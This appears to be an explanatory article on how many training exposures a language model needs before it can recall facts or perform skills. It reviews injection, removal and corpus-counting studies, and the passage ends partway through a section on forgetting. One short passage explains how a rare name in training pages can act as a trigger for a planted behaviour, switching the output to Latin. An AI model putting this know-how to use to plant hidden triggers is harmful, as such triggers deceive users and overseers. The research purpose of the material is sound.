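# How few training documents does it take to teach a language model a specific skill?

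## Documents, exposures and skills: what is being counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers now train these models on trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Models learn some abilities, such as using English grammar, from material that appears throughout this text, and others from very little material. Any large collection of text has a long tail, meaning the many facts and topics that each appear in only a few documents.

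A developer who tries to delete every page about a dangerous procedure from the training data will probably miss a few, and needs to know whether those are enough to teach a model the procedure. Published estimates of how many it takes range from a handful of examples to thousands. They vary partly because of real differences in how models learn, and partly because researchers use the same terms while counting and testing for different things.

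### How pretraining works

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. A token is a word or a fragment of one. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, might split "This is preposterous!" into "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and an exclamation mark (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). A model has a fixed vocabulary, generally of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Because longer words are split into several tokens, a text has more tokens than words. In their lecture notes *Pretraining*, Hewitt and Deas equate roughly 985 million words of books with 1.3 billion tokens.

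At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares that forecast with the token that really follows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": given the first three words, what probability did the model assign to "chocolate"? The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6, so the penalty climbs as the right token becomes less expected. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the loss is

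$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often many billions of them) inside the network.

Training lowers this loss by gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens with up to 94.4 million tokens per step, which means at least roughly 350,000 steps. A page of 1,000 tokens makes up about one part in 94,000 of a batch of that size. The page directly affects the model only in steps whose batches contain it, and its effect in those steps is combined with that of the rest of the batch.

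Training can also split a document into pieces. Hewitt and Deas explain that developers join documents together, with a separator between them, and cut the result to fit the batch, because padding short documents with blanks would waste computing power. A cut can therefore separate a rule from the examples that illustrate it.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model, after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and 45 billion for all the post-training stages, which include fine-tuning. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, likewise treats most other methods as ways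 of using what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. If this is broadly right, it makes sense to look for the origin of a skill in the pretraining documents, though fine-tuning can also teach things that pretraining left out.

### Four things a model can gain from a text

A web page might describe an invented calendar with ten months of 36 days and five extra days at the end of the year. The page names the inventor, explains how to convert ordinary dates, and works through two conversions. A model trained on this page could learn several quite different things.

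A model trained on a document might be able to recite its opening paragraph. This is verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. The usual test is to supply the first few words and compare the model's continuation with the original. Only copies and near-copies of the paragraph count as exposures here. The model has to get a long run of tokens right, which is easy for a stock phrase and hard for a string of random digits.

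A model trained on a page that names an inventor might be able to recall the name. When counting exposures to a fact, the wording does not matter, so a news item or forum post that mentions the inventor also counts. A fact takes less to store than the page's exact text, perhaps a single link between two names. But the question may come in a form that no training text used, so a model that can complete the page's sentence about the inventor may still fail to answer it.

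Suppose next that every page on the site switches to Latin after the calendar's name. A model trained on these pages might learn to do the same. The name is then a trigger, and the switch to Latin is a triggered behaviour. A model that can already write Latin only has to learn when to do so, and because the name is rare elsewhere in the corpus, hardly any other text contradicts that rule.

Finally, the model might be able to convert a date that the page never mentions, such as placing the hundredth day of the year on the 28th of the third month. This is a skill, meaning the ability to solve new instances of a task rather than repeat instances seen in training. Exposures are hardest to define for skills. The page with the rule counts as one, and so does a table of converted dates. A school worksheet on division with remainders is harder to classify, because it never mentions the calendar but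 trains most of what the conversion requires. A model that already divides well may need only the rule, but one that cannot divide could read the rule many times and still get the dates wrong.

A threshold for one of these gains therefore cannot be used as a threshold for another. Careless testing also confuses them, because a model that has memorized the page's two worked conversions will pass a test of the skill if the tester asks only for those two dates.

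### Documents, tokens, exposures and share

A document is one continuous text in a training corpus, such as a web page, an article or a code file. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes 18.71 billion raw documents containing 25.25 trillion tokens, an average of about 1,350 each. According to Held, recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

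A set of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each holds one million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, their share, meaning the fraction of all training tokens that carry the fact or skill, is one in 15 million, or about 0.0000067%. Batch size doesn't change this share, but it does change how many training steps pass between the documents. If the developer shuffles the corpus, trains on it once and uses batches of 94.4 million tokens, training takes about 159,000 steps, and one of the documents appears about every 159 steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, training takes 3.75 million steps, and one of the documents appears only about every 3,750 steps, but it fills a far larger part of its batch.

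The same million tokens weigh very differently in other collections:

| Training data | Total tokens | Share of one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, post-training | 45 billion | 1 in 45,000 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 1 in 5.9 million |
| Worked example | 15 trillion | 1 in 15 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 33 trillion | 1 in 33 million |

The token count for a fact depends on which tokens are taken to carry it. If each of the 1,000 documents states the fact in only one 20-token sentence, counting only those sentences gives 20,000 tokens, a share of one in 750 million. The count also depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens that would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. Shares are mostly unaffected by this, provided that the same tokenizer is used for both the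 fact and the full training data.

An exposure is one instance of training the model on a text that contains the fact or passage, or demonstrates the skill, in question. The number of exposures differs from the number of documents because some documents are duplicates and training does not use every document exactly once. In the web collection behind *Olmo 3* (2025), 67% of the 38.7 billion documents left after basic filtering were exact duplicates. The developers removed these, so a count from the raw web would greatly overstate the model's exposures. They then repeated some sources and used only part of others. A pool of 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages supplied 152 billion tokens of the final mix, about four and a half passes on average, while only about two thirds of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text was used.

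The number of passes through the training data can differ even between models in the same family. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model of the earlier OLMo 2 family went through its pretraining mix once, and the 32-billion-parameter model went through its mix one and a half times. Anyone who compared the two by counting only documents would attribute some of the effect of the extra half pass to model size.

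### Three ways to measure

Researchers can count how often a fact or phrase appears in a natural corpus that is open to inspection, then compare the count with how well a model knows the item. This requires no training and covers thousands of real facts at once, but the searches are crude. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched indexes of two open corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and had to try each phrase with and without a capital letter and with straight and curly apostrophes. Exact searches like these miss every paraphrase. The Dolma index was also only a proxy for the mixture on which OLMo 2 was trained. The main weakness of counting is that it gives only correlations. A fact that appears often also tends to have more related pages around it and to appear in better-known sources, and a count alone doesn't show which of these helped the model learn it. Skills are harder still to count, because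 no search string picks out the documents that teach, for example, long division.

An injection experiment deals with the correlation directly. The researcher adds a known number of made-up or marked texts to the training data and then tests what the model learned from them. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) calls these planted texts by their common name, "canaries". Since the texts exist nowhere else, the researcher knows exactly how many exposures the model gets and can vary their number, timing and wording. However, a fact about a made-up person may be harder to learn than one about a real but obscure person, because the corpus usually contains related information about the real person, such as their relatives, employer or home town. The results therefore apply most safely to text that resembles the planted text.

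In a removal experiment, the researcher trains a second model without the texts in question and compares the two. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives the standard definition for a single training example x:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'),x)]$$

A is the training procedure, S and S′ are random subsets of the corpus with and without x, and M measures how well the resulting model does on x. The subtraction makes the definition useful. *TRAP* (2026) explains that it cancels whatever the model would have learned about x from other data and leaves the effect of x itself. For example, a model may complete a proverb or a line of routine code that was not in its training data, because the rest of the corpus makes the ending obvious. Such a text scores high whether or not it is in the training subset, so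 the difference is near zero.

The main obstacle to measuring this quantity is the compute needed to train extra models. For any model already in use, the right-hand term describes a training run that never happened. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) therefore treats the quantity as a causal effect with one unobserved outcome, much as an economist would treat the effect of a policy. Training a single model without x does not give a firm answer because, as *TRAP* points out, a comparison between one pair of models is affected by randomness in the data split and in training. The early experiments used 400 trained models, which is infeasible at the scale of a modern pretraining run.
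Measuring a skill also requires finding every document that contributes to it, since any that the search misses will still teach the skill to the model meant to be trained without them.

Injection and removal results can also differ and both be correct, because injection tests how many documents are enough when nothing else in the corpus helps, while removal tests whether particular documents were necessary given everything that stayed in. Fifty pages might be plenty to teach a skill, but deleting them might change nothing if fifty others teach it too.

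### When an ability counts as elicitable

All three designs end with a test, and a model can fail it despite having the ability. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, by prompting or light fine-tuning. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The prompt may contain only the request or also include worked examples, from one to about a hundred in the range Chang and Bergen give. Light fine-tuning changes the parameters using only a few examples.

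An ability counts as elicitable when such treatment makes the model perform it on new cases, and when the same treatment does not do so for a comparable model that never had the ability. Without the second condition the tester might be teaching the skill while claiming to uncover it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to put a number on the difference. They take the loss on each fine-tuning example just before the model trains on it, subtract the loss that the finished model has on fresh examples, and add up the results:

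$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\right]$$

The total estimates how much generally useful information the parameters gained from the examples. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a latent ability from an absent one because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a model can behave identically in both cases before fine-tuning starts.

A failed test does not prove that a model lacks a skill. The model may have the skill but not recognise the task from the question's wording, or it may give the right answer in a form that the grader rejects. It may need room to write out intermediate steps. Any fine-tuning used in the test may have had too few examples or poor settings. A failure shows only that the methods tried, at that level of effort, did not bring out the skill. A success is easier to interpret, once the tester has ruled out that the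 model recited a memorised answer or learned the skill during the test.

The number of documents a skill appears to require also depends on how the skill is tested. Small models often perform at chance level on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so *Olmo 3* judged its small trial models by the probability each assigned to the correct answer. That probability can rise long before the model starts to give the answer unprompted. An experimenter who scores only finished answers might conclude that a skill takes 500 documents when a finer measure would have shown learning after 50. Better elicitation can also lower the number.

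## How often a fact must appear before a model can recall it

Researchers have measured how models learn facts more thoroughly than how they learn anything else from text. Facts are easy to test because they have definite answers, and a corpus search can find documents that mention the things a fact connects. Estimates of how many exposures a model needs still range from about ten to many thousands. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted as an exposure and how it phrased the question.

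### Counting documents in natural corpora

In the founding study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many pretraining documents could have taught a model the answer to each of thousands of factual questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in. Because exact searches miss paraphrases, they used entity linking, in which a program finds each mention of a person, place or thing and connects it to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" lead to the same entry. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question (Dante) and the one in the answer (Florence). Linking 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

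The researchers then tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on the questions. The models had between 125 million and 176 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four solved examples but no reference text, and an answer had to match an accepted answer exactly. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

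This is a correlation, and questions about rare facts might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested that by giving people the questions along with the background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The fame of the entities alone doesn't explain the result either. The total number of documents that mentioned Dante, or the total that mentioned Florence, also predicted accuracy overall. But neither number predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

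The researchers also tested what happens when the relevant documents are removed. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. Then they grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had only a few, so the deletion made little difference there. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may explain a little of the gap. The experiment is still strong evidence that the relevant documents helped the first model answer the questions.

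Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare facts. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The points fell almost on a straight line. Extending the line to human accuracy gave a size of more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times that of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 10^15, and its appendix shows that the estimate changes a good deal with the choice of models and questions. The BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of only about 300, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

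The researchers also did not expect larger corpora to help much. At ten points per tenfold increase, five times as much text would add about seven points. Facts that are rare in one corpus also tend to be rare in the others. When the researchers ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of the five corpora, the rankings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97.

At about the same time, Mallen and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result by a simpler method in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Kandpal and colleagues report that Mallen's team used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia as a proxy for its frequency in the training data, and found that accuracy closely tracked popularity. Mallen's team also found that models did better on rare facts when a search system supplied relevant text. Popularity is easy to look up, even when a model's training data is secret,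 but it can't be used to work out how many documents a model needs to recall a fact.

### What newer models show

Both studies are now dated. Kandpal and colleagues wrote that the largest models of their day were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while recent open-weight models are trained on 15 to 40 trillion. If the number of pages about an obscure fact grew in proportion, a fact that appeared in ten documents then might appear in several hundred now.

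Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references, which an automated system checked. They found that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how well the training data covers the topic. In symbols,

$$\text{recall} \approx \sigma(a\ln N + b\ln f + c)$$

where N is the number of parameters, f is the frequency of the topic in the training data, σ is a function that climbs from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. These two variables explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. Smith and colleagues compare recall to picking a signal out of noise. A frequent topic gives a stronger signal, and a larger model has less noise because its facts interfere less with one another.

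Recall depends on N and f only through the product N^a f^b, so a larger model needs fewer exposures to reach the same recall, and no single number of documents is enough for models of every size. The S-shaped curve also suggests that the old forecast of 10^18 parameters may be too high. Accuracy rises slowly near the bottom of such a curve and then faster, so a straight line drawn through the slow part would overestimate the size a model needs. This evidence is only suggestive, because recalling references is a different task from answering trivia.

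Exposures to an entity under different names, such as a person's full name and nickname, seem to add up. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data. How often an entity appeared under the exact name in the question predicted the model's accuracy, but how often it appeared under any name predicted it better. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining data, gives more accurate counts than string searches. Even with these counts, frequency alone did not fully explain which facts a model learned and which it forgot. The point in training at which a fact first appears may also matter.

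### How many facts fit into a model

Injection experiments avoid the uncertainty about counts. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on made-up biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose these at random, except for the place of work, which follows from the employer. Each biography had six sentences, with wording chosen from about 50 templates per sentence. They then trained models only on these biographies.

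Because the facts are random, it is possible to say exactly how much information they contain. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, plus a choice of two pronouns, so one person's details amount to

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6\ \text{bits}$$

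A model that gives every detail about a person with certainty gets credit for all 47.6 bits, and one that guesses at random gets none. For a model in between, Allen-Zhu and Li start with 47.6 bits and subtract the model's loss on the tokens that carry the details, ignoring predictable stock phrases. They add up the bits for all the people, include a few more for the names, and divide by the number of parameters.

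After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of very different sizes stored a maximum of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits, or about 4.2 million biographies at 47.6 bits each, not counting the names. At 100 exposures, it can hold about 2.1 million. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A later estimate, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) attributes to Morris and colleagues (2025), puts the capacity of similar models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

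These figures describe a model filled to capacity, so they don't mean that a fact needs 1,000 exposures. In the 1,000-exposure runs, a model with spare capacity learned nearly all the biographies when these came to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Exposures and parameters can partly replace each other. A model needs about twice as many parameters to hold the same facts after 100 exposures as it does after 1,000.

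The design of the network makes a difference mainly when exposures are few. A transformer, the design behind most language models, combines attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Allen-Zhu and Li compared an updated version of the 2019 model GPT-2 with several alternatives:

| Design | Capacity after 1,000 exposures | Capacity after 100 exposures |
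|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 2 bits per parameter | About 1 bit per parameter |
| LLaMA and Mistral | About the same as GPT-2 | Up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 without MLP layers | About the same | More than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

LLaMA and Mistral stored less because their gated MLP layers, which multiply two intermediate results together, are harder to train. Replacing these with standard MLP layers in LLaMA closed most of the gap. The mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts uses only about 9% of its parameters for any one token, yet it stored nearly as much as a model that uses all of them.

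The surrounding text mattered far more than any of this. In another set of runs, seven eighths of the training tokens were from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw. The model learned almost nothing about these people, but the extra text slowed its learning of everything else. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of about 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no extra text. Extra text that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Web text is full of one-off details such as product serial numbers, so a threshold measured on clean biographies may be much too low for it.

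### Fictional facts in web text

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts about things that don't exist, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts, averaging about 20 tokens, in the style of blog posts, advertisements, news items and forum replies. The researchers scattered these through the ordinary web text used to pretrain models with 360 million parameters, which trained on about 7.2 billion tokens. They then tested the models on five four-choice questions about each fact, none of which had appeared in training.

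Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In English, it rose from 34% with no exposures (guessing would give 25%) to 96%. The curve may have flattened partly because scores near 96% have little room to rise, and partly because there were at most 300 texts per fact, so a model with 1,000 exposures must have seen many of them several times.

Measuring how much a model learns from exposures to a fact requires also testing it with no exposures. Gaber and colleagues built a second set of facts about invented people with common names, and the models scored 60% without having seen any of them. The researchers suspect that the models drew on knowledge about real people with the same names, or that the questions were too easy. Accuracy on this set levelled off at about 87%, only about 27 percentage points above the score with no exposures.

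The main purpose of the study was to find out whether an exposure in one language helps a model answer in another. For each fact the researchers recorded the number of exposures in languages A and B, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

The ratio of β_B to β_A is the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. Between English and Arabic, it averaged 0.9% in the small models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, 1,000 exposures in Arabic would help with an English question about as much as nine in English. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 5.9%. This lack of transfer can occur even without differences in grammar or vocabulary. When the researchers made two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens, nothing carried over between them. When they translated Arabic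 word by word into English tokens, the ratio rose to 12.6%. Adding up documents across languages therefore badly overstates how many exposures count towards an English answer, at least for models of this kind.

### Why natural counts are higher

The largest BLOOM model needed around 10,000 relevant documents to pass 55% accuracy on TriviaQA, but a model almost 500 times smaller made most of its gains on invented facts within about 300 exposures.

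Gaber and colleagues suggest that natural counts include many documents that name the entity without stating the fact. A page about Italian literature can mention both Dante and Florence without giving Dante's birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some useful information. Their counting method also tends to produce high counts because, when a question names several entities, it uses the one that shares the most documents with the answer.

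But at that average rate, 10,000 relevant documents would still include about 3,300 that state the answer, more than ten times 300. The correction could be larger for famous pairs, since well-known people and places appear together for many reasons, but other differences must contribute too. An injected text is about 20 tokens long and contains little besides the fact, whereas a typical web document has more than 1,000 tokens and may state the fact once in passing. The tests also differ, since picking an answer from four options is easier than producing it in exactly the accepted form. Trivia questions can also combine several facts, such as one that asks which of the architect's New York buildings was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930.

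For a rare fact, then, the injection figure is the better estimate of how many clear statements a small model needs, while the natural count better predicts how many matches a search of a real corpus will find before a model knows the answer. More precise counting could bring the two figures closer together. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), for example, counts a fact only when a single sentence seems to express it.

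### Rewording and copying

An exposure also helps more when it states the fact in a new wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, created a single biography for each of 100,000 invented people, with the sentences always in the same order, and trained models until they could reproduce these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, and larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not help.

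Accuracy rose sharply when the pretraining data contained several versions of each biography, with different phrasing or shuffled sentences. Gaber and colleagues interpret these experiments as showing that five versions were enough. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the inside of the models to find out why the variation helped. A model trained on varied biographies stored a person's details almost entirely at the person's name, so a question containing the name could retrieve them. A model trained on only one version spread the details over all the words of the biography. It could continue the text, but a question on its own lacked most of those words, which the model needed as cues.

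The capacity experiments show the same pattern with larger numbers. Models trained 1,000 times on one fixed text per person stored almost 2 bits per parameter, nearly as much as models trained on 1,000 different versions. Yet the models trained on one fixed text could use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions, even though both groups had the same number of exposures.

Rewording some facts also helps a model recall others. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy improved for everyone else too. Adding questions and answers about half of the people to the pretraining data also helped. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. In both cases the model had to learn to look up details by name for some people, and could then do so for the rest.

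In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to use this to teach a model from a small collection of real texts, 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They first tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 4,609 four-choice questions about the texts without letting it see them, and it got 39.49% right. Training it further on the texts themselves lowered the score slightly, to 38.15%. The researchers suggest this may be because the texts differ a good deal from ordinary pretraining data and because each presents its knowledge in too few ways.

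Their remedy, EntiGraph, has a language model list the important entities in a text, such as fluoride and enamel in an article about dentistry, and then write about how they are related in that text, two or three at a time. A list of entities has many pairs and triples, so this produces a lot of varied text without adding outside facts. EntiGraph expanded the 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, and training on these raised accuracy to 56.22%. The original model reached 60.35% when it could search the texts while answering. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each equal gain required more additional text than the last.

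Yang and colleagues also tested plain paraphrasing by having a model repeatedly rewrite the texts at three levels of difficulty. They stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was clearly rising more slowly than with EntiGraph. Five versions of a biography are enough for a fact like a birth city, which is a single link between a person and a place. But a question about a short story may depend on how two characters are connected through a third, and paraphrasing won't make that connection explicit if it isn't in the original text.

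Most of the benefit seems to have come from rearranging what was in the books rather than from new knowledge supplied by GPT-4, the stronger model that wrote the synthetic text. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but had a much weaker model write the text, one from the same family as the model they were training. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve

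*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, October 2026) separates learning a fact from learning to answer a question about it. The experiment used two copies of Pythia-410M, a pretrained model with 410 million parameters. Both copies read the same 1,000 invented facts about the capitals of countries, but one read them only as plain statements, while the other read them in five forms, including questions, instructions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both copies were then trained identically on 1,000 new countries and capitals, each written as a statement and seen about eleven times.

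Both could complete the new statements almost perfectly. In other forms, none of which had appeared in the preparation or the later training of either copy, they differed enormously:

| Request | Prepared with statements only | Prepared with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
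| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

More exposures did not close the gap. Jang and colleagues trained the statements-only copy four times as long, or about 44 exposures per fact, and it still scored 0.0% on the list form ("- Capital of X:"). Preparation helped even when it taught the model nothing true about capitals. A model prepared with wrong capitals later gave the right new ones on the list form 63.9% of the time, and one prepared with currencies did so 90.0% of the time.

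The model that scored zero had learned the facts, as shown by its success with statements and by direct evidence from inside the network. Jang and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before the answer to "The capital of X is" and substituted it at the same point in the list request that had failed. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The substituted state cannot have been supplying the answer, because a state recorded while the model was answering about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%.

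In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models could not recall facts they had seen in only a single fixed wording, but those models were trained from scratch on biographies alone. Here eleven exposures to a single fixed wording were enough, provided that the model had learned from other facts how to respond to similar requests. When the researchers prepared a model with statements only and then wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms, accuracy on the list form rose to 38.1% for facts that appeared only as statements. With 20%, it was 74.4%. Rewording the same 5% as other plain statements gave just 0.3%, so the improvement came from practice with requests, and variety by itself had almost no effect.

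Eleven exposures is also far below the 300 or so in Gaber and colleagues' curve, but the two figures are hard to compare. Jang and colleagues used a model that already knew English, and each of their training batches held only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 1.57 million for Gaber and colleagues, so each fact had much more influence on the training step it appeared in. The run was short, which left little time for forgetting between exposures. Their easiest test also repeated the training sentence word for word.

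Models can fail to recall even well-stored facts in reverse. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) gave models a detail and asked them to name the person it belonged to. The models had stored the facts perfectly, but their accuracy was practically zero whatever the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4 had the same weakness.

For ordinary questions, the gap probably shrinks as pretraining text becomes more varied. After preparation with statements only, Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8% on the list form, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is only slightly larger, scored 60.3%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on what a model has already learned about a form of request, and they expect it to differ in larger models and in those fine-tuned to follow instructions. A small model that fails a question about a rare fact may therefore have been trained on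 the fact often enough but on too few questions of that kind.

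## What each repetition changes, and how soon it fades

A model's average loss on a corpus falls smoothly during pretraining, but its loss on a single sentence can fall, rise and fall again. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and tracked its predictions on a million tokens of text outside the training data. Predictions of individual tokens often improved or worsened suddenly, at similar points in all five runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. Whether a model ends up knowing something rare therefore depends on how much it learns from each exposure and how much of that it retains until the next.

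### One exposure, step by step

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much each repetition changes a model and how soon the change fades. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining partly trained versions of the open model OLMo on the original data in the original order, replacing a little of it with the passages. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart, and forty appeared ten times in ten different wordings. Ordinary training then continued for 1,500 more steps.

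The researchers tested the models with 15 unfinished sentences per passage. Five came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. After every step, they recorded the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending.

The probability jumps after a step that includes the passage. It takes several steps to peak because the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, uses momentum, blending each new gradient with those of earlier steps. The passage therefore keeps affecting the parameters for a while. Then the probability starts to fall. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined facts. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. Longer pretraining gives a model more exposures to a fact but doesn't increase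 the gain from each one. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.

To describe the decline, Chang and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gain that was left t steps after the last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}},\qquad R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

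Here ℓ is the log probability of the correct ending and a is the decay constant. If a is 0.25, a quarter of the original gain disappears between steps 10 and 100, another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, and so on. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. For the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, the results were:

| Test | Decay constant, identical copies | Decay constant, reworded copies | Gain gone after, identical copies | Gain gone after, reworded copies |
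|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 billion tokens | 234 billion tokens |
| Paraphrased sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 209 billion tokens | 759 billion tokens |

The decay constants are direct measurements, but the token counts are much less certain because the 1,500 steps of follow-up covered only about 6 billion tokens. Beyond that, the counts are extrapolated along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

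Part of the fading is built into the training procedure. AdamW, a standard optimizer, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step before adding the new update. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, worked out how quickly this erases an update. If the learning rate stays constant, the fraction of an update that is still directly present in the parameters after n steps is

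$$(1-\gamma\lambda)^n$$

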